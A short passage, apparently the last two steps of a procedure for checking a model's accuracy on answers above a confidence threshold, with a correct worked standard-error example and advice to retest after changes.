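7. Look at how many answers passed the threshold. If 100 did and 85 were right, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be below 80%, and the test needs more questions.
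8. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the instructions or the kind of question.
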